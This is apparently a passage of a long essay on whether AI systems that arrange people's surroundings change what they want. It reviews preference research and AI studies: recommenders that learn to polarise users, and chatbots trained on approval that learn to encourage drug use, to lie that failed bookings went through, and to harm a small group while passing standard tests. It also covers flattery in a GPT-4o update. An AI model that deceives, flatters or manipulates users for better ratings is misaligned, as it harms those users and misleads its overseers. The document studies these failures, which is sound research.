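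An AI that raises her empowerment doesn't need a theory of her true preferences, and it gains nothing by changing her tastes unless the change affects what she can do. Its power-seeking may also be less dangerous if it hands the power it acquires to people. Researchers have tried the idea mostly in small artificial worlds and with flying vehicles, which are very different from a choice between a clinic and a bar.

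In one of these experiments, an autopilot shares the controls with a human pilot and tries to keep the pilot's empowerment high. A craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground, so an autopilot that gives empowerment too much weight keeps hovering while the pilot tries to land. Ana would have the same problem with an AI that wouldn't let her sign a lease. People want options partly so that they can eventually choose one and give up the others.

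The measure also depends on what counts as a different outcome. Cutting an apple into eight pieces gives a person more things to pick up but takes away the option of a whole apple, and the formula doesn't determine whether they have gained. A choice between two identical bars counts as one bit, the same as a choice between Town and the clinic, while a feed with a million videos counts as nearly 20. Sugden worked with Peter Jones on a possible remedy, which measures a person's freedom by how well their options serve the range of preferences that would be reasonable for someone in their position. But someone then has to decide which preferences are reasonable, so the AI is no longer neutral about what is worth wanting.

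Empowerment can even be the same whether or not Ana can come back. Suppose she starts in Town and the AI measures only where she could be living in two months. She could be in Town or in the Retreat, so she has one bit, whether or not the Retreat locks its door behind her. If the measure covers where she lives in each month, the open Retreat allows four sequences, or 2 bits, and the locked one allows three, or about 1.58. The AI would also take the lock into account if it cared about her empowerment after the move, which the lock reduces to 0. But then it would refuse to let her lock herself in at the clinic.

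Ana would have more options if she could decide where the choir rehearses, but the other singers would have fewer. An AI that serves all of them needs a way to weigh one person's options against another's, and it must decide how to treat someone who wants more power in order to take it from the rest. Some versions also measure empowerment by what the person believes they can do, so an AI could raise it by lying, for example by telling Ana that a disconnected lever opens the door. She might stop trusting the AI after she pulled the lever, but it could still lie about things she never tests.

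The feed shows the most important gap in the formula, which measures what would happen if Ana chose to leave, but not whether she ever would. She has her one bit as long as the door would open if she pushed it, even if the AI has made sure that she will never want to.

### Losing control without losing options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, think this is likely to happen by default. They argue against the common idea that an AI is safe if it does what people intend. Like Carroll and colleagues, they argue that an AI that tries to satisfy what people want will tend to change what they want, and they expect it to narrow what people consider doing as well. They think this can happen even if the AI doesn't seek power. They want AI systems to treat preserving human agency, meaning people's long-term control over their lives, as a separate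 goal from giving people what they want.

They support this with simulations in which AI systems recommend actions to people. The systems are truthful, don't coerce anyone and aim to do what people intend. They learn by temporal-difference learning, repeatedly adjusting their estimate of an action's value based on what follows it. Even in these favourable conditions, biases that arose by chance could grow and reduce people's agency. When the systems could also affect what people valued, they changed those values drastically, even though their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on people.

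Even such a weak influence could matter if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose Ana's liking for the feed moves up or down by one unit a day at random, and the AI adds an upward push of 0.05 units a day. The random moves mostly cancel out, so after 400 days they will typically have taken her only about 20 units in one direction or the other. By then the AI's pushes will also have added 20 units, and after that their total will exceed the typical random change. Real influences on people are not random steps, and friends and habits may pull someone back, so we can't use this calculation or a simple simulation to work out how much a real assistant would change its users.

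Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard-coding a limit on how far an AI may influence people's values. They also argue that people's sense of being in control is a poor guide, since it can persist when someone else is causing their actions. They conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to judge for themselves whether people are losing agency. Sugden would presumably regard such an AI as another guardian. If it stopped Ana from watching the feed to protect her agency, it would be overruling her choice. It might be right to do so, but she could no longer settle the matter by saying what she wants.

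### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building AI systems to follow standards that fit their role instead of matching anyone's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate what that ideal involves. A good human assistant books the trip the client asked for and points out that the hotel has bad reviews, but doesn't move the client to another city because the client would like it there. These standards would stay the same even if Ana's tastes changed completely. A doctor at the clinic has a different role, which allows more freedom to press her but has stricter rules about when to do so.

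People have argued for centuries over the standards for established roles, but nobody has ever had the job of arranging everything around another adult. Companies have started to write standards for the AI systems they sell. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company's models should behave, both tell the models to respect people's decisions about their own lives and not to manipulate them. Those instructions suit an assistant that gives advice, since Ana can ignore the advice and go to rehearsal. An AI that already arranges her news, her evenings and the people she sees would influence her decision before she made it, so it could respect her decision as instructed and still have chosen the outcome.

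## Do people know which environment they prefer?

If an AI asks Ana where she wants to live, she will answer even if she has no settled view, and her answer may rest on a poor guess about what living there would be like. The reader's rule requires people's preferences over environments to be stable enough to act on. Researchers have tested indirectly whether they are in several studies, nearly all on American students.

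### Leaving a machine you already live in

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, which they would believe were real. Most people say they would not plug into it for life. Philosophers have often taken this to show that people want a real life as well as a pleasant one.

Felipe De Brigard, also a philosopher, suspected that people were refusing to give up the life they knew, whether or not it was real. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, he asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they already lived in such a machine and could now leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to return to their real life when he told them nothing about it, 13% when he told them they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when he told them they were multimillionaire artists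 in Monaco.

These percentages fit three groups of 24 students, in which 13, 3 and 12 chose reality. With groups this small, the 54% could be off by about 20 points either way, so the study can't show whether Monaco attracted students more or less than an unknown life. But if students had cared above all about living in reality, far more would probably have chosen it.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours a similar explanation and adds that people may dislike the risk. Basil Smith objected that the reversed case, in which people already in the machine choose whether to unplug, is not a fair comparison, because those who unplug also lose the friends they made inside,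 and staying for those friends need not be a bias. Smith's experiments suggested that concern for these friends made status quo bias look stronger than it was, but probably didn't account for the whole effect.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) accepted that the reversed cases were also biased and tried to write a less biased one. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story shifted answers towards the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger for whom neither life was the status quo shifted them by 40 points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses the objection that philosophers' judgements should count for more than ordinary respondents'. That objection may matter for a theory of well-being, but an AI that chooses environments for ordinary people would have to deal with their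 answers.

These results are evidence against the idea that a person will rank environments in much the same way wherever they start. They fit von Weizsäcker's idea of adaptive preferences, and they suggest that an AI relying on stated wishes could get a different answer by describing the person's present situation differently. However, the students only imagined living in a machine, whereas Ana's tastes actually change when she moves.

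### Guessing what life is like elsewhere

People can also misjudge a place they have never lived in. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. They randomly assigned some students to rate their own lives, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied), and the others to predict the ratings of a student at one of the other universities who shared their values and interests.

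After adjustment for demographic differences, Midwestern and Californian students' ratings of their own lives differed by only 0.01 points. But Midwestern students predicted that someone like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californian students predicted a gap of 0.64.

The students were right that Californians liked their weather more. Satisfaction with winter weather was about four points higher in California. But they were wrong to assume that this would make much difference to how people felt about their lives overall. On a five-point scale, students rated climate as more important to someone in the other region (3.28) than to someone in their own (3.06). Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion. People considering a move focus on what would be different, but once they live there they mostly think about other things.

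Nobody in the study moved, so it can't show how moving would affect a student. The two regions' samples also differed considerably in ethnic make-up, though white students alone gave nearly the same ratings in both (2.95 and 2.98). A harder problem is that Californians and Midwesterners may use the scale differently, perhaps by comparing themselves with their neighbours. Comparing Ana's 9 with her 6 raises the same doubt.

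If we take the ratings at face value, an AI that acted on predictions like these could move thousands of students to California without making them any more satisfied. An AI that went by later satisfaction would have no reason to move them, but it would need to be careful about how it asked people to rate their satisfaction. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the two answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people's preferences also vary depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

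However, Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of research on how well people predict their feelings, concludes that they usually know whether a change will feel good or bad but tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel. So Ana would probably dislike her first month at the clinic, but perhaps less than she expects.

This kind of error differs from the change in Ana's tastes. Her rating of 2 for the Retreat accurately reflects her tastes in town, and her later rating of 9 doesn't make it a mistake. Evidence that people predict badly therefore supports an AI that helps Ana see what a place would be like for her as she is now, much more than it supports one that dismisses her 2 because the Retreat would change her.

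### The cost of being able to change your mind

Anyone unsure about a place would probably want to be able to leave it, and under several of the views so far, Ana could go back. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found that people wanted to be able to change their choice but were less satisfied with it when they could.

In one study, 64 Harvard students took a photography course, made two prints each and chose one to keep. Some could swap it for the other over the next few days, while the rest could not. During that time, the students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept by a wider margin than those who could swap. Only one student swapped. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the option to swap to make no difference. However, the students knew before choosing whether their choice would be final, so those who couldn't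 swap might have chosen more carefully.

A second study with 60 students ruled this out. They ranked nine art posters and chose between those they had ranked third and fourth. After the students chose, Gilbert and Ebert told them whether they could exchange their poster within the next month. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students who couldn't exchange it ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher on average, while the 15 who could exchange it ranked it about the same as before. Again, students asked to predict the effect did not foresee it.

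Gilbert and Ebert described both versions of the poster study to 89 other students, and 66% said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges.

The samples are small and some of the results are barely statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about how large the effect is. The second study supports the first, but posters are very different from places to live. Kanwal and Tran note that people often value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. A student's preference between their third and fourth favourite posters is probably much weaker than Ana's preference for Town. Gilbert and Ebert also say that being able to change one's mind may well be valuable when choosing a home, job or spouse one knows little about.

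Even so, the finding is a problem for an AI that judges itself by later satisfaction, because it could raise Ana's rating of the Retreat by cancelling the bus back. An AI that went by her behaviour might also cancel the bus if she never took it, and she might not, since almost no one swapped their print. An AI that went by what she said she wanted would keep it running. Someone who thinks Ana should decide for herself can accept that the option to leave makes her a little less content and still want her to have it, since they didn't give her the choice to make her content.

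In the poster study, 22 of the 60 students chose the poster they had just ranked fourth over the one they had ranked third. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that some may have had only a weak preference, while others may have had another reason, such as choosing a present for a roommate. An AI that went by the rankings alone would have given these students the poster they turned down, but if it had gone by their choices alone, it might have misjudged which poster they liked more.

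### Using what you would rather abolish

A person's choices within an environment can also conflict with their preference about the environment itself. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured both in American college students who used TikTok or Instagram, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025.

The main results come from 371 students who used TikTok and 235 who used Instagram. Each student first considered a series of payments for deactivating their own account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then considered payments for deactivating when the researchers had also offered money to the other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they decided whether all participating students, including themselves, should deactivate, and how much money they would accept or give up for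 this. The researchers told the students that their answers could determine real payments and deactivations, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
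| Share who would be better off if everyone left | 60% | 46% |

To explain how this can happen, Bursztyn and colleagues write u(1, X) for how well off a person is using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for how well off they are without it. They set a world where nobody uses it at zero. A person is in a "product market trap" if

u(1, X) − u(0, X) > 0 and u(1, X) < 0.

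So the person is better off using the platform than being left out, but would be even better off if nobody used it. For the average TikTok user, u(1, X) is −$24 and the difference is $55, which makes u(0, X) −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, they are $24 worse off using it and would be $79 worse off if they alone left. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for staying.

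An AI that inferred preferences from behaviour would conclude that students liked living with TikTok, because they used it every day and wouldn't leave for less than about $55. For many of them, that would be wrong. Watching them after everyone else had left might not correct the mistake. On average, students still wanted $39 to leave when others had been asked to leave too, so their behaviour could still suggest that they wanted TikTok back.

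This result is some of the best evidence for the reader's distinction between the two levels of preference. A student can, without contradiction, choose TikTok in a world that has it and prefer a world that doesn't. The result also poses a problem for Sugden's standard of opportunity, because many students would pay to take an opportunity away from everyone, including themselves.

The share of students who are trapped is less certain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%. The researchers would have carried out a mass deactivation only if they had recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they did not reach that share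 at any university. Students had put the chance of a mass Instagram deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps. Users put a large positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them. So the negative results for social media probably don't come from how the researchers asked the questions or from a general dislike of technology.

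But the wording still mattered. When the researchers simply asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. With money involved, the figures were 60% and 46%. Bursztyn and colleagues note that the two measures are closely correlated across individuals, but an AI using the simple question would conclude that Instagram was the more unwelcome platform, while one using the measure with money would conclude that TikTok was.

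### Telling people instead of deciding for them

An opponent of paternalism could accept that people often misjudge environments and still deny that an AI should choose for them. If students overestimate how satisfied people are in California, an AI could show them how satisfied Californians say they are. Students who still wanted to move there for the beaches would no longer be making that mistake.

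Some evidence suggests that knowing more helps. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics were in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic put good moods at 32% and bad moods at 43%, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative put them at 53% and 20%. Having such a friend or relative may not have caused the difference, but it probably corrects some mistakes people make when they imagine a life they haven't lived.

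Ana would have trouble knowing whom to ask. Former patients could tell her that they hated their first month at the clinic and now rate it a 9, but people who had spent a year in front of the feed would say much the same about the feed, and both groups could be honest. To decide between the two places, she would also need to know how many people in each group still sang, kept a job or could sit through a dinner, and to decide for herself how much each of these mattered.

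Information is less useful to the students on TikTok. They may understand their situation very well, but no student can get a TikTok-free campus by quitting on their own. An AI that controlled the whole campus could give them one, though about 40% of the TikTok users didn't want it. The students could also vote on it, and the AI would then only have to carry out the result.

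## Do systems in use steer the people they serve?

A vote by the students on TikTok would mean less if an AI had spent the past year choosing what they read about the app. In Carroll and colleagues' theory, an AI rewarded for people's later satisfaction can earn more reward by changing what those people want. But a system with such an objective may never learn to influence people. Researchers have looked for such learning in simulations, training experiments and products that people use.

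### Simulated users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can score higher by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether myopic reward, which counts only the next score, prevents this. In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move, with these scores:

| | It defects now | It cooperates now |
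|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that cares only about the present round should therefore always defect and score −0.5 a round, even though always cooperating would give it 0. Moving Ana is like cooperating, in that it brings a loss at first and a gain later.

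Under ordinary training, the learners defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often cooperated. Q-learning, another common method, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs even without population-based training, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate when its earlier cooperation was raising its reward, which made cooperating look better than it was.

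They also tried population-based training in the simulated news service that Farquhar and colleagues later reused. With it, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation is built so that users' interests change, so the results aren't evidence that real readers' interests would, but they do show that developers can increase a system's influence on its users by changing the training method while keeping the reward the same.

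Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that could gain by first showing people posts they disliked. The recommender shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users who see posts from the opposing side become more likely to click on posts from their own, a simplified version of an effect other researchers had reported among real social media users.

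One simulated user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from him on average. If seeing ten right-wing posts raised his rate for left-wing ones to 75%, the highest the simulation allows, then showing him those ten followed by 20 left-wing posts would get 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

The trained recommender did something similar. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which way a user leaned, the second quarter mostly showing posts from the opposing side, and the rest showing posts from the user's own side. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, including some with preferences not seen in training. It mostly showed the centrist user centrist posts, because it could gain nothing by changing him.

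Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a much simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best. The simpler recommender earned about as many clicks, so a company could have given up the deliberate polarising and lost few clicks. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their system, it kept learning to polarise people.

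### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained real language models but still simulated the users with other language models, which also rated the chatbot's replies. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. They then retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process several times.

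The study used four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it higher if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it mentioned the error. In a third, users asked about politics and liked it when the chatbot agreed with them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with extreme opinions.

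The remaining setting is the most like Ana's case. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot higher for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. It changed what people did because this improved their later ratings, much as an AI might move Ana to get her later 9s. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

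In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and to encourage harm only with them, while treating the other 98% properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a system that looks safe on average can still be dangerous to a few people.

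Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. This reasoning sounds paternalistic, but it may not reflect what produced the replies.

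These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In the therapy setting, the users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the chatbot rewarded that desire and didn't need to create a new one. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, which the theory predicts should lead to more manipulation. Harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase, but the training was unstable, so this result is weak evidence of what a better method would produce.

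Developers often train chatbots using a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. More recently, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested in *Who's in Charge?* whether such a model favours answers that take over a person's judgement, for example by telling them what to value when they ask. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let the preference model choose among them. Choosing from more replies, which selects more strongly for what the preference model favours, barely changed the share of such answers. Training with this preference model would therefore not have pushed a chatbot strongly towards taking over, but it would not have discouraged it either.

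### Chatbots that people use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

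In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that a new memory feature made the sycophancy stronger.

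OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company's explanation does fit what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users the year before. But flattery can get a thumbs-up without changing what anyone wants, so a model can learn to flatter without any incentive to change people's preferences.

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied a much larger set of ordinary conversations, using Claude to classify 1.5 million that people had with it between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less faithful to their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

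Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each kind appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

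In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Users had usually asked Claude to decide who was right in a quarrel or to give them a script, and they rarely objected to the answer.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. In the December sample, the researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had visibly become less their own, the category closest to Ana's change of taste. But they could detect such a case only if the user showed it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may see no reason to complain.

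They separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest subjects. They could not determine why. Newer models may have contributed, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

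More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Experiments on persuasion measure how far a system can change people's views when someone instructs it to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the average shift in ratings for each group of human persuaders, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted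 them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won mostly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

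Most of the change in opinion did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. An AI that persuaded Ana to like the Retreat might therefore have to keep persuading her for the change to last, although an AI that ran her flat would have many chances to do so.

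Studies reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) disagree about how much knowing a person helps an AI persuade them. One found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others found that personalisation had only small effects and that factual detail had much larger ones. If the smaller estimates are right, an AI that had spent years learning Ana's values would not be much better at persuading her than one that had just met her.

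### The sceptical reading and the worried one

Someone who doubts that the theory describes real systems has little reason to change their mind, because none of these results shows an AI choosing a person's surroundings in order to change what they want. The systems that learned to influence people for a higher score did so with simulated users that researchers had designed to reward that behaviour. Real products have shown flattery, bad advice and excessive deference, mostly at low rates. The persuasive chatbots were following instructions, and their effects faded.

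A more worried reader would answer that fairly simple methods quickly found these strategies, including some that the designers had tried to rule out. Williams and colleagues' chatbot harmed 2% of users while passing the usual tests, so low average rates in real conversations are not very reassuring. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, and a system that changed someone's tastes a little each week could leave no sign in any one conversation.

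The sceptic seems right about what researchers have shown, but the studies of real users would probably have missed gradual steering, because none of them tracked what the same people wanted over months of ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues did contact people again months later, but they were measuring the lasting effects of brief conversations about politics and charity.

A field experiment on feeds could get closer. A company could randomly give some users a feed ranked by what they are likely to click on and others a feed ranked by what they say they want to see. If people preferred the second feed, this would show that clicks are a poor guide to what they want, just as usage was for many students on TikTok. To learn whether the ranking changes what people want, the company would have to ask both groups about their tastes at the start and again many months later. It would also have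 to ask about more than the feed, because Ana's loss of interest in the choir would not show up in her opinion of the videos.

Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the system chose posts because of their effect on people's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its influence if it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations never affected anyone's preferences. Researchers can simulate that world, but they can't recruit real users whose preferences never respond to what they see. This uncertainty matters most to the feed's designers, who need to know whether changing the system's objective would help.

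### Does approval afterwards show consent?

Consent has to be given before the act. If a surgeon operates on a patient who has refused, and the patient later thanks him, he still operated without consent. Likewise, if a company found that its feed had changed people's tastes, it couldn't claim they had in effect agreed just because nearly all of them were pleased. Ana gave her 9 after the AI had moved her, so it isn't permission for the move. At most, it is evidence that she would have agreed if she had understood what the move would do to her.

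Approval afterwards is weaker evidence that people would have agreed beforehand if those who would have refused also end up approving. Suppose an AI influences 1,000 people, half of whom would have agreed beforehand if they had known the result, and 90% of that half approve afterwards. If the influence leaves people's standards alone, perhaps only 20% of the other half approve. Then 450 of the 550 people who approve, or 82%, would have agreed. But if the influence also changes the standards people judge by, perhaps 85% of the other half approve. Then only 450 of the 875 who approve, or 51%, would have agreed, so approval is almost no evidence of prior agreement. Disapproval would still be weak evidence that someone would have refused, because 75 of the 125 people who disapproved would have.

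The ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined fit this pattern. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they appeared to have acted or judged against their own values. People who had sent a message that Claude wrote could reread it and think "it wasn't me", whereas most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy still believed it and had no reason to complain.

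Part of this contrast comes from the method, since the classifier often identified actions against a person's values by the regret the person expressed, and people who regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more independent-minded reply. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which some people may have and endorse. Someone who asks for a script has consented to receiving one, but probably not to becoming unable to write to their family without it.

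People may also approve of a conversation because they can't see what was wrong with it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In the donation experiment, participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. So an AI could misinform someone and persuade them to give money, and they could still be grateful for the conversation.

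OpenAI relied on user approval when it launched an update to GPT-4o. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the update seemed slightly off, but users had rated it well in trials that compared versions of the model. People complained after the launch. They may not have been the same people who had approved of the update, so the episode doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. It does show that a quick rating can miss a fault that becomes obvious when millions of people use a system every day.

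Later approval still has some value. People thank teachers who made them read difficult books, and few would dismiss their thanks because the books changed their taste. But those people have usually left the classroom, read other things and met people who disagree. For the same reason, approval from a patient who has been home for a year is better evidence for the clinic than approval from one who is still there. A company could ask people whether they approve of its product months after they stopped using it, though it would have to find enough of them.
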